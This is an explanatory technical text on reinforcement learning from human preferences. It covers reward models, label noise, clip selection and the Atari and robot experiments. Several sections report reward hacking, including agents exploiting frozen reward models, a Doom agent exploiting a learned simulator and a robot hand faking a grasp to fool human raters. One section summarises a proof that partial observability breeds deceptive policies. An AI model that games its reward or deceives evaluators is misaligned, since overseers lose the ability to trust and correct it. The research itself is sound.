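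Comparisons provide less information if people never make mistakes, because they then give only the order of the clips' total rewards, which may not determine the size of those totals. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth +0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse it. In both cases an error-free judge prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, so the answers are identical.

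Mistakes are useful because people make them more often when two clips are close in value, so their frequency measures the gap. In practice, this measurement can be very imprecise. If the gamble's rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a person comparing the win with the safe outcome would choose wrongly about once in 60,000 times when the win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 times when it is worth 9. Someone who used all 5,500 comparisons in the Atari budget on this one pair could easily see no mistakes in either case.

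Skalse and colleagues say that their results hold only if the assumed pattern of errors is right, and that other patterns may not reveal sizes at all. They find that, within a single environment, most kinds of feedback except error-free comparisons leave only ambiguities that don't affect the best policy. Moving to a new environment is riskier because events that were impossible during training may become possible. No comparison has constrained the rewards for those events, so they depend on how the network generalises.

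### Scores, single frames and rankings

In the 2017 test, comparisons worked better than exact scores on the robot tasks, which used 700 synthetic labels per run, but not consistently on Atari, which used about 5,500. The model that learned from scores minimised the squared error, which is a problem when clips' totals vary widely. Predicting 90 for a clip worth 100 adds 100 to the loss, while predicting 1.5 for two clips worth 1 and 2 adds only 0.5 for the pair, so training mostly reduces errors on large totals and does little to capture small differences. With comparisons, the model only has to predict a higher sum for the better clip. On Atari, clipping the rewards had already removed most of the variation.

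Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing clips with single frames, but only on the robot tasks, because the Atari reward model needs several frames in a row. Single frames would have required considerably more comparisons to match the results from the robot clips, which lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame, as expected when one answer covers more steps.

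The choice of clip length also depended on how long people took to judge the clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed rose in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, and people typically answered in three to five seconds. This rule is a sensible way to save labour, but it doesn't guarantee that a clip is long enough to show whether a move was good.

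A person or program can also rank several items at once. The *Plackett-Luce model* extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. With two items, it is identical to Bradley-Terry. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked an AI model that takes images and text as input to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. A ranking of five implies ten pairwise comparisons. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length did about as well as the pairwise methods or better, and the best setting succeeded 86% of the time on average. Choosing the best of three lengths after seeing the results favors the ranking method, so this is stronger evidence that rankings are competitive than that they are superior. People may also find five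 similar clips much harder to rank than a program does.

### Whether people judge by summed reward

So far, the mathematics has assumed that people choose according to the reward collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues think this is wrong. They propose that people judge how well the agent acted, which they measure by *regret*, the amount by which its actions fell short of the best possible play. If nothing in the environment is random, a clip's regret is

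$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[R + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward collected in the clip and $V^*$ is the return from a situation under the best possible play. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of 0.

Suppose an agent in a corridor is five squares from a goal and every step costs 1, with no discounting. The best possible return from any square is then minus its distance from the goal. In clip A the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away:

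$$\text{regret}_A = -5 - (-2 - 3) = 0, \qquad \text{regret}_B = -5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$$

Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If the same Bradley-Terry formula uses regret instead, and favors the clip with lower regret, the probability that people prefer A is $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$, which is surely closer to what they would do.

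The two models can even predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the damage comes after it ends, but the second has lower regret. In games of chance, regret also separates good decisions from good luck, so buying a winning lottery ticket can still count as a mistake.

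To test the models on people, the researchers built a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted small amounts. Participants recruited online learned these values by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On preferences held back from fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The summed-reward model typically gave the person's answer a probability of about 0.54 and the regret model about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

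When there were few preferences, fitting rewards with regret also produced near-optimal driving more often than fitting them with summed reward. With larger datasets, both methods always did. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret would identify a reward with the right optimal policies, even if those preferences contained no mistakes. Preferences based on summed reward can't guarantee this.

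This may not apply to Atari, because Christiano and colleagues asked for something different. They told people to pick the clip in which better things happened, judging only what they saw and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. Those instructions should push people towards judging by summed reward, though perhaps not completely. Ibarz and colleagues gave similar instructions, but their human labeller in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and collect an easy hit after the restart.

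*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge clips by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged by summed reward. The model then learns something like each action's *advantage*, which is the action's Q-value minus the Q-value of the best available action. An exact advantage would be a perfectly good reward. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent can reach the maximum return of 0 only by playing optimally. But comparisons between equal-length clips can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every advantage, because it would raise both clips' totals by the same amount. If every advantage comes out slightly too high, good play earns a small reward at each step and the agent has a reason to keep the episode from ending.

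Regret is much harder to use in training. Calculating it requires finding the best possible play under every reward the program considers. On their grid, Knox and colleagues approximated this with policies they had computed in advance, for rewards that were weighted sums of known features. Doing the same for Atari from pixels would mean solving the game again and again while the reward was still changing. Using regret also means assuming that people recognise optimal play, which is doubtful for someone who has only tried a game for five minutes.

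### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The 10% correction assumes that careless mistakes are equally likely on every pair. Ibarz and colleagues later measured error rates fairly close to 10% in people. Such mistakes average out over enough comparisons, because even if 30% of answers are reversed at random, the better clip still wins 70% of the time.

Even heavy label noise can be tolerable when it follows the assumed model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the error-free answer. The scaling trend was the same as with perfect labels, though the fit was slightly looser. But 300,000 is more than 50 times the number of comparisons people made for each Atari game, and the paper's theory predicts that the trend appears only after more comparisons when labels are noisy.

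Real mistakes probably depend on what the clips show. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers with error rates from 10% to 40%, who made more mistakes when two clips looked alike, when the robot's joints moved with very different force, or when the reward model was unsure. They used these teachers to test RIME, a leading method for detecting and removing wrong labels, on several simulated robots. RIME was designed for random mistakes, and some of the patterned mistakes badly damaged its performance. In most settings, a method with no filter did better.

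On a simulated walking robot, RIME performed better with mistakes tied to joint force than with random ones. But the experiments show that a filter can make results worse when its assumptions about the mistakes are wrong, and the same caution applies to the fixed 10% rate. The teachers were programs here too, so we can't tell from this study which patterns of mistakes are common in people.

### Whether preferences are harder to learn from than rewards

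A program that knows the true reward can produce every comparison, but the comparisons don't always reveal the reward. Learning from preferences therefore looks harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that for many problems the extra difficulty is small, at least when measured by how much the agent has to practise. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

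Their method uses people's comparisons to supply rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. It keeps a set of all the reward functions consistent with the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, the method checks whether the functions in the set give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. If they don't, it has people compare the behaviour with a fixed reference many times and uses the inverse of the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the share of comparisons favouring the behaviour into a reward. For example, if the share is 82%, the behaviour's reward is about 1.5 higher than the reference's.

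The agent then needs no more practice than it would with the true reward, if its learning algorithm tolerates small errors. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long the agent trains. In the Atari work, likewise, a reward model supplies nearly all of the agent's rewards.

The proof assumes that the true reward is among the method's candidates, that the formula linking rewards to choices is known, and that a slightly larger gap in reward always makes people noticeably more likely to choose the better option. Wang and colleagues show that if either of the last two assumptions fails, the best policy can be impossible to determine, however many answers people give.

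A method that needs little extra practice can still require a lot of human time. For problems small enough to store in a table, the bound on questions grows with the square of the number of situation-action pairs, while the bound on episodes grows in direct proportion to that number. With 100 situations, 4 actions and 20-step episodes, the bound on questions is at least 320 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are upper limits and the real requirement may be far lower, but the guarantee limits practice, which is easy to get in a simulator, more tightly than human judgment. The method also needs independent answers to the same question. One person asked 50 times would probably repeat the first answer, while answers from 50 different people would reflect how much they disagree as well as how large the gap is.

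The third assumption is especially restrictive. The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is 0.25 where two clips are equally good but only about 0.000045 where the gap between them is 10. Since the bound on the number of questions contains the inverse square of the smallest slope, allowing gaps that large multiplies the bound by about 30 million. Earlier bounds for language models also grew exponentially with the size of the rewards, and some researchers suspected that this was unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents the first algorithm without this exponential growth.

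Other recent theory suggests that the penalty for using preferences is small. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn only the total reward of each run, and gives the same guarantee for agents that receive comparisons between runs instead. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) show that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward in problems with a single choice and no later consequences. All of these results assume the Bradley-Terry model, so they don't cover people who judge by something other than summed reward or make systematic mistakes.

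Some preferences don't fit any reward. A person might prefer clip A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps by paying attention to a different feature each time. No three numbers can be ordered that way, so a reward model must get at least one comparison wrong. For such cases, Wang and colleagues replace the best policy with a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that may choose at random and that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time. If these three preferences are equally strong, the winner produces each clip a third of the time.

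## Training the agent and the reward model together

Christiano and colleagues didn't collect all their comparisons first and train an agent afterwards. They ran three processes at the same time:

1. The agent plays the game. The reward model gives each step a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of it.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this play, and a person compares them.
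3. Gradient descent refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

These processes run asynchronously. The agent trained for 50 million steps in about a day, so it took more than 2,000 steps in the few seconds a person needed to judge one pair.

The table compares this arrangement with the original DQN and with the DQN variant that Ibarz and colleagues trained on preferences.

| | DQN (2013) | A2C with preferences (2017) | DQN variant with preferences (2018) |
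|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Game score | Reward model | Reward model |
| Changes to the reward function | None | Continuous | Every 100,000 steps |
| Experience used for updates | Last million frames, stored with rewards | Latest 80 steps | Last million steps, stored without rewards |
| Comparisons per run | None | 5,500 | Up to 6,800 |

### A reward that changes during training

When the reward model changes, rewards stored in DQN's replay memory become outdated. Suppose an early reward model gives a Pong screen a reward of 0.10, and a later model, fitted to more comparisons, gives the same screen −0.05. If the best next Q-value is 2.0 and γ = 0.99, the target should now be 1.93. A program that stored the old reward would keep training towards 2.08, even though people's later comparisons had corrected that reward.

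A2C avoids most of this problem because it has no replay memory. It runs 16 copies of the game, takes five steps in each, updates the network on those 80 steps and discards them. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return. When an action leads to more reward than the estimate, the update makes that action more likely. Only the estimate still reflects older rewards, and it adjusts as training continues. Christiano and colleagues note that others had already used this type of algorithm successfully with changing rewards.

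Ibarz and colleagues kept the replay memory but didn't store rewards in it. Whenever the program draws a batch of transitions, it computes their rewards by running the current reward model on their screens. A transition stays in memory for a million steps and the reward model changes every 100,000, so the same transition can have about ten different rewards in that time. Recomputing corrects only the $r$ in DQN's target. The other term, the best next Q-value, reflects earlier rewards until further updates correct it. The agent learned anyway, and Ibarz and colleagues judge DQN and A2C comparably successful, so learning from preferences doesn't depend on A2C.

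A changing reward also makes exploration more important, because an agent that has settled on one way of moving can't discover that the reward model now scores another higher. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the bonus their learning algorithm gives for varied actions.

### When the comparisons arrive

Before the Atari agent starts learning, people compare 500 pairs of clips from a random policy, and the program trains the reward model on these comparisons for 200 passes. Without this pretraining, the agent might learn bad behavior from an untrained reward model and never unlearn it.

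After that, comparisons arrive at a falling rate, roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5}{5 + T}$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps in millions. If the remaining 5,000 comparisons follow this curve, they start at about 420 per million steps and end at about 38. Half of them arrive in the first 12 million steps. This schedule gives the agent a reasonable reward early on and saves some comparisons for situations that only a better player reaches.

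The reward model in the 2017 Atari work trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run, the first 2,500 had dropped out. Discarding old comparisons keeps the model fitted to current play but removes evidence about mistakes the agent has stopped making. Ibarz and colleagues instead kept every comparison.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some of their results suffered because contractors labelled at an uneven pace, and a burst of labels covers only a narrow part of the game. In the 2018 experiments with human labellers, new labels arrived about every six hours. The agent took about 1.2 million steps in between, equal to 22 hours of play at normal speed.

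### Choosing which clips to compare

Human time is limited, so it seems sensible to ask about the pairs that would teach the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and rewarded the agent with the average of their rescaled outputs. To choose which pairs to ask about, the program drew ten times as many as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

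Suppose the three models put the probability that the person prefers the left clip at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The variance is about 0.11, and whichever clip the person picks, at least one model was badly wrong. If all three models instead put it at 0.5, the variance is 0 and the program skips the pair, although no model can predict the answer. Skipping the pair makes sense if the clips are equally good, because the answer would teach the models little.

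Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and report that it worsened performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and the extra models slowed down the updates, so they went back to a single reward model and random clips.

One possible reason is that pairs that confuse the models can be poor choices for labelling. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENIOR* that a clip of a robot barely moving may be selected because the models are uncertain about it, even though it says little about the task and invites wrong labels. Their method favours pairs in which the robot's gripper moves a lot and in clearly different directions. On a simulated door-lock task, it reached nearly 100% success with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. But the teacher was a program that read the true reward, so the experiment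 doesn't show that people find these pairs easier to compare. Part of the gain came from a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations similar to those in the labelled clips.

Other recent tests support Ibarz and colleagues. *LEMUR* (2026) chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed and found only a modest gain over random choice on a simulated running robot. The amount of behaviour in each question mattered more. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested selection on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Judges preferred the trained model's answers hardly more often than with random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent some training runs of one small model from collapsing. They tested only one selection rule, which differs from the 2017 rule, so a better one may exist. Even so, random choice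 is a strong baseline that takes almost no computation.

### Keeping the goal out of the other inputs

Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score, as in the 2017 experiments, because a test of learned rewards is fair only if nothing else reveals the goal. With the score visible, the reward model might have learned from a few comparisons that rising numbers are good, without learning anything about the game.

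They also followed the 2017 experiments in hiding lost lives and finished games from the learning algorithm, since episode endings can reveal the goal too. In a DQN agent, this changes the target for a fatal move. If the agent sees the ending, the target is just $r$. If the ending is hidden, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the first screen of the next game. With $r = 0$ and a best Q-value of 2.0 on that screen, the target for dying rises from 0 to 1.98. Dying can even look attractive if the new game is worth more than the current position.

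The agent therefore has to learn from the comparisons that dying is bad. When people supplied the comparisons, they were told to treat a clip showing a death as definitely bad and a clip that began after the death as average play.

Small errors in these precautions can ruin an experiment. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally covered the on-screen score slightly differently in the recorded demonstrations than in the agent's frames. In the games where training relied most on demonstrations, the agent's score fell to zero.

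### Maximising a reward model that no longer changes

The fourth premise of the argument for comparisons is that an agent does what people wanted if it maximises the reward predicted by the reward model. This premise fails most clearly when that model stops learning while the agent continues.

Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to the endless rallies mentioned earlier. A program with access to the true score made the comparisons in this test, so human error can't have caused the problem.

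A likelier cause is that the comparisons covered only early play. A random agent loses at Pong by an average score of about 21 to 0.6, so its clips show about 35 lost points for every point won. These clips provide plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad, but very little that winning one is good. A reward model fitted to them therefore learns to penalise lost points, and the agent can avoid that penalty by keeping a rally going.

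Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, after it had learned from a full schedule of synthetic labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though an accurate reward from the first step should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score fell sharply, because the agent had found behaviour for which the model predicted too much reward.

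These models had been good enough to train one successful agent, but they failed with the next because their comparisons covered only the situations that the first agent had reached. A new agent explores differently and can reach situations where nobody has checked the model's output. If the model gives too much reward for a behaviour there, training makes that behaviour more common.

Agents also exploit errors in other learned models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which an agent practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs. This worked only because the network predicted the effects of those movements incorrectly, and it would have failed in the real game.

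### How new comparisons correct the reward

If people keep comparing clips as the agent trains, clips of the agent exploiting errors in the reward model start to appear. People prefer the other clip in the pair, and refitting the reward model to their choices lowers the reward for the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples chosen to fool it.

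A comparison is most useful here if one clip shows the exploit and the other doesn't. If the exploit fills a share $p$ of the agent's play and the program picks clips at random, the probability of such a pair is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The chance that exactly one clip in a pair shows the exploit is 2% when the exploit fills 1% of play, 50% when it fills half, and 2% when it fills 99%. People are therefore most likely to correct an exploit while it is spreading. Once it has taken over, both clips in most pairs show it, and the reward model has to rely on older comparisons or on small differences between the clips.

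Corrections can also come too slowly. On the 2018 schedule, each round of 100,000 steps supplied about 50 new comparisons at first but only about five at the end. The allowance for 10% random answers adds to the delay. If the reward model strongly overrates the exploit, a comparison in which a person rejects it counts as a probable random answer and hardly changes the model.

Despite these weaknesses, the correction worked well in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. During joint training, the true score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong. This is good evidence for a limited form of the premise, in which maximising the reward model gives people what they want as long as they keep correcting the model and can see what needs correcting.

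### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

Sometimes people can't see the fault. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its empty hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera.

In the frozen Atari models, the reward didn't match the labels that people or a program would have given. With the robot hand, the reward model could predict people's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because people mistook a fake grasp for a real one. More comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced the fake grasp. A held-out set of comparisons wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because its labels would contain the same mistake.

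Some of the agent's random early movements happened to look like a grasp from the camera's position. People preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common, so the agent didn't need to understand the people watching. Hiding the gap between hand and object may also have been easier to learn than a real grasp.

OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The fix worked because somebody had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. OpenAI concedes in its post that the method is only as good as people's sense of what looks correct.

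In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically. They assume that people see only part of what happens and judge clips by what they believe happened. They prove that, under certain conditions, training is guaranteed to produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, go out of their way to make a good impression, or both. If the training method correctly models what people can and can't see, people's answers sometimes reveal the reward up to a constant. In other realistic cases, no amount of feedback is enough to determine what people want.

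### Getting by with fewer human judgments

Joint training needs people to be available throughout, so much recent work tries to reduce how often the program asks them for comparisons. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this by gathering more useful experience. It trains several models of the reward, of how the environment responds to actions, and of long-term value. While comparisons are still available, the agent plans towards situations that it expects to give a high reward or on which the models disagree. On simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels, this needed less practice on average than earlier methods.

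Another approach is to use a cheap automatic judge for most pairs. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a network that measures how well an image matches a sentence such as "open the door". It labels every pair by which clip matches the task description better. A program then compares each label with the reward model's prediction:

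- If they roughly agree, it keeps the label.
- If they disagree very strongly, it reverses the label.
- If the case is in between, it may send the pair to a more reliable judge, such as a person or a large AI model.

The better judge's answers also train the cheap one. Across eight simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched an established one with 50–80% fewer expensive judgments. When the cheap judge had already learned a related task, 2,500 judgments worked as well as 25,000. In this case, sending the better judge uncertain pairs did work better than sending random ones, perhaps because the cheap judge was most likely to get those wrong. Reversing labels is riskier because it assumes that the reward model is right whenever it strongly disagrees with a label.

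### Replacing people with vision-language models

A *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text as input, can also do all the labelling. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show such a model two images from the agent's play and ask which is closer to the goal. They fit two reward models to the answers. One rates single images, and the other compares the current image with a slightly earlier one and rewards progress.

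The second model helps when no single image is better than another. In one test, the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Rewarding progress worked, but rewarding single positions failed because any position on the ring is ahead of some positions and behind others.

In the game Minecraft, an agent trained this way milked a cow 95% of the time, compared with 38% for an agent trained on a detailed hand-written reward. The hand-written reward did better in two of the four tasks, and each result came from only three training runs. The labeller, a 2024 model called Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the correct image in 70% to 91% of test pairs, depending on the task. Several smaller models did little better than guessing. Current models may well be more accurate, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can exploit.

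Some of the mistakes are clearly exploitable. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, on videos of real robots. The model gave a perfect score to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the monkey was supposed to go, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

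### Errors that rising success can hide

Checking the true success rate would have exposed the problem in those examples, but not in a case that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a frozen vision-language reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's signal for a completed task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

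Robometer had passed the usual accuracy test by scoring a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had barely done anything. When the failures were all wrong-drawer failures, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving far from where it started. The best policy under this penalty changes the probability of each outcome according to

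$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \, e^{r/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the outcome's reward and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. The table applies the formula to invented numbers, with β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 20% | 0.8 | 41% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 15% | 0.7 | 25% |
| Achieves little | 65% | 0.1 | 33% |

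The reward model ranks the three outcomes correctly, and the robot succeeds twice as often. Even so, the robot also chooses the wrong drawer more often, because that outcome scores far above the failures that make up most of its early attempts.

The effect carried over to a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials before training and 24.2% after training on Robometer's reward, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. Luo and colleagues removed most of the effect in simulation by re-rendering each video with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting place, and scoring it again. The re-rendered video showed the upper drawer closed, so opening it no longer earned a reward. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

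## What the Atari experiments with human preferences found

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on each of seven Atari games in three ways. Some agents learned from the game score. Some learned from a reward model fitted to synthetic labels that a program produced by checking which of two clips had earned more points. The others learned from a reward model fitted to the choices of contractors, who made 5,500 comparisons per game in about five hours. The researchers judged every agent by its game score.

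"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports the average of three runs for agents trained on the game score and for agents trained on synthetic labels, but only one run per game for agents trained on human labels. Training runs with identical settings can end at quite different scores, so a small gap between human and synthetic labels in any one game may be due to chance.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of synthetic labels used for Atari. It gives 350, 700 or 1,400, the same figures as for the robot tasks, but then mentions 3,300 labels in the Atari results. It also compares human labels with 40% fewer synthetic ones, which again comes to 3,300. The smaller figures were probably copied from the robotics section by mistake.

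### Seven games with the score hidden

The method worked best in Pong and Beam Rider, where 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match agents trained on the score. In Seaquest and Q*bert, agents trained on synthetic labels eventually played at a similar level to those trained on the score, but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached that level, though the Space Invaders agent often got past the first level and the Breakout agent scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels. Random play scores 1.2 in Breakout, and the human expert of 2013 scored 31.

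In most games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels. Often 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another or worked at an uneven pace.

Q*bert was the clearest failure. An agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The player scores by hopping onto cubes to change their colour, and a clip of less than two seconds shows only a few hops.

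In Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the score. Points come from overtaking, and an agent that steers at random rarely overtakes anyone, so A2C had little to learn from. The synthetic labels had the same problem because they were based on the same points. People shaped the reward without being asked to. They tended to prefer any clip in which the car was making progress towards passing another, which rewarded the agent for getting closer.

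In DeepMind's public account, which is blunter than the paper, Leike and colleagues call the Enduro result superhuman and write that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Q*bert and Breakout. The paper describes the Enduro result as comparable to DQN's and counts Breakout among the games with substantial improvement. The paper's description of Breakout seems fairer, because a score of 20 is poor but far better than random play.

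### Simulated robots

The eight robot tasks included making a one-legged robot hop forward, making a four-legged one walk and keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 comparisons, which take less than an hour, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, though their results varied more between runs. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the tasks, and contractors who didn't know the method supplied the rest.

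The four-legged robot, called Ant, did significantly better with human labels than with synthetic ones. The instructions were to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, and only then at its speed. The task's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less helpful.

Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward. One conference reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper found this suspicious and expected the synthetic labels to do strictly worse, because they come from the true reward and can't contain more information than it does. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped, because it also gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

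This explanation is possible because an agent can learn faster if it gets the same information sooner. Matthew Rahtz, who reproduced the OpenAI and DeepMind paper as a side project, looked at the rewards his model predicted after training on synthetic labels. In his notes, he reports what looked like a small positive reward in Pong whenever the agent hit the ball.

The difference may also have less interesting explanations. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues suggest the scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions. Training on the true reward with the same scale and bonus would help settle the question, but they don't report doing this.

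### Behaviours with no score

Given the method's purpose, the most important tests were those without an existing reward. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

OpenAI also had someone write a reward for the backflip by hand, which took two hours. The result was

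$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3 \times \text{height} + 0.1 \times \text{effort} + 0.05 \times \text{backslide})$$

where backroll is the speed of backward rotation, backslide is the speed of backward travel, and effort adds up each joint's motor command times its speed. A formula for the backflip did exist, then, although it wasn't obvious. The robot trained on it managed to flip, but OpenAI describes the flip as much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

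This was one attempt at a reward formula, and the researchers who developed the preference method judged the result by eye. They, not contractors, also made the comparisons for these new behaviours. The backflip therefore shows that people can teach a behaviour they have no reward for, but it is weaker evidence that non-experts can.

The third behaviour was driving level with other cars in Enduro. The person comparing clips preferred ones where the agent neither passed other cars nor was passed. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it. The result is useful because the screen, controls and cars are the same as in ordinary Enduro, so an agent that had only discovered what the game encourages would have overtaken.

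### How much of the training people saw

The paper's abstract says that people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. This is correct for the main Atari experiments, where the share was at most 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues give a figure of about 0.1% in another version of the abstract, and DeepMind's public account repeats it. But 0.1% of 50 million steps is only 50,000 steps, or 1,000 comparisons.

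The shorter experiments don't quite fit either claim. The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice, and 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes, or 1.1% of that time. For driving level with other cars in Enduro, 1,300 pairs cover 65,000 steps. The agent trained for 4 million frames, so the share is about 1.6% if those frames are agent steps and about 6.5% if they are screen frames.

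The percentage of the agent's experience that people compare depends heavily on how long the agent trains. If an agent trained twice as long with the same comparisons, the percentage would halve, but people would have done the same amount of work. The number of comparisons, or the hours they take, is a better measure of human effort.

### Adding demonstrations in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with recordings of an expert game tester in nine games. The recordings contained between about 12 and 84 minutes of play per game. The full schedule of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at the 750 labels an hour they assume.

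Before the main training, the agent learned to imitate the expert's demonstrations. During training, the expert's moves stayed permanently in the replay memory, and an extra term in the loss pushed each expert move's Q-value above those of the alternatives by a fixed margin. In some runs, the program also created comparisons without human input, called automatic labels. It paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first batch with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's clip as better.

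The table shows average scores for agents trained with demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and automatic labels. The next column gives scores for the same kind of agent trained with demonstrations and the true reward, and the last gives the expert's average score in the recordings.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
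| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
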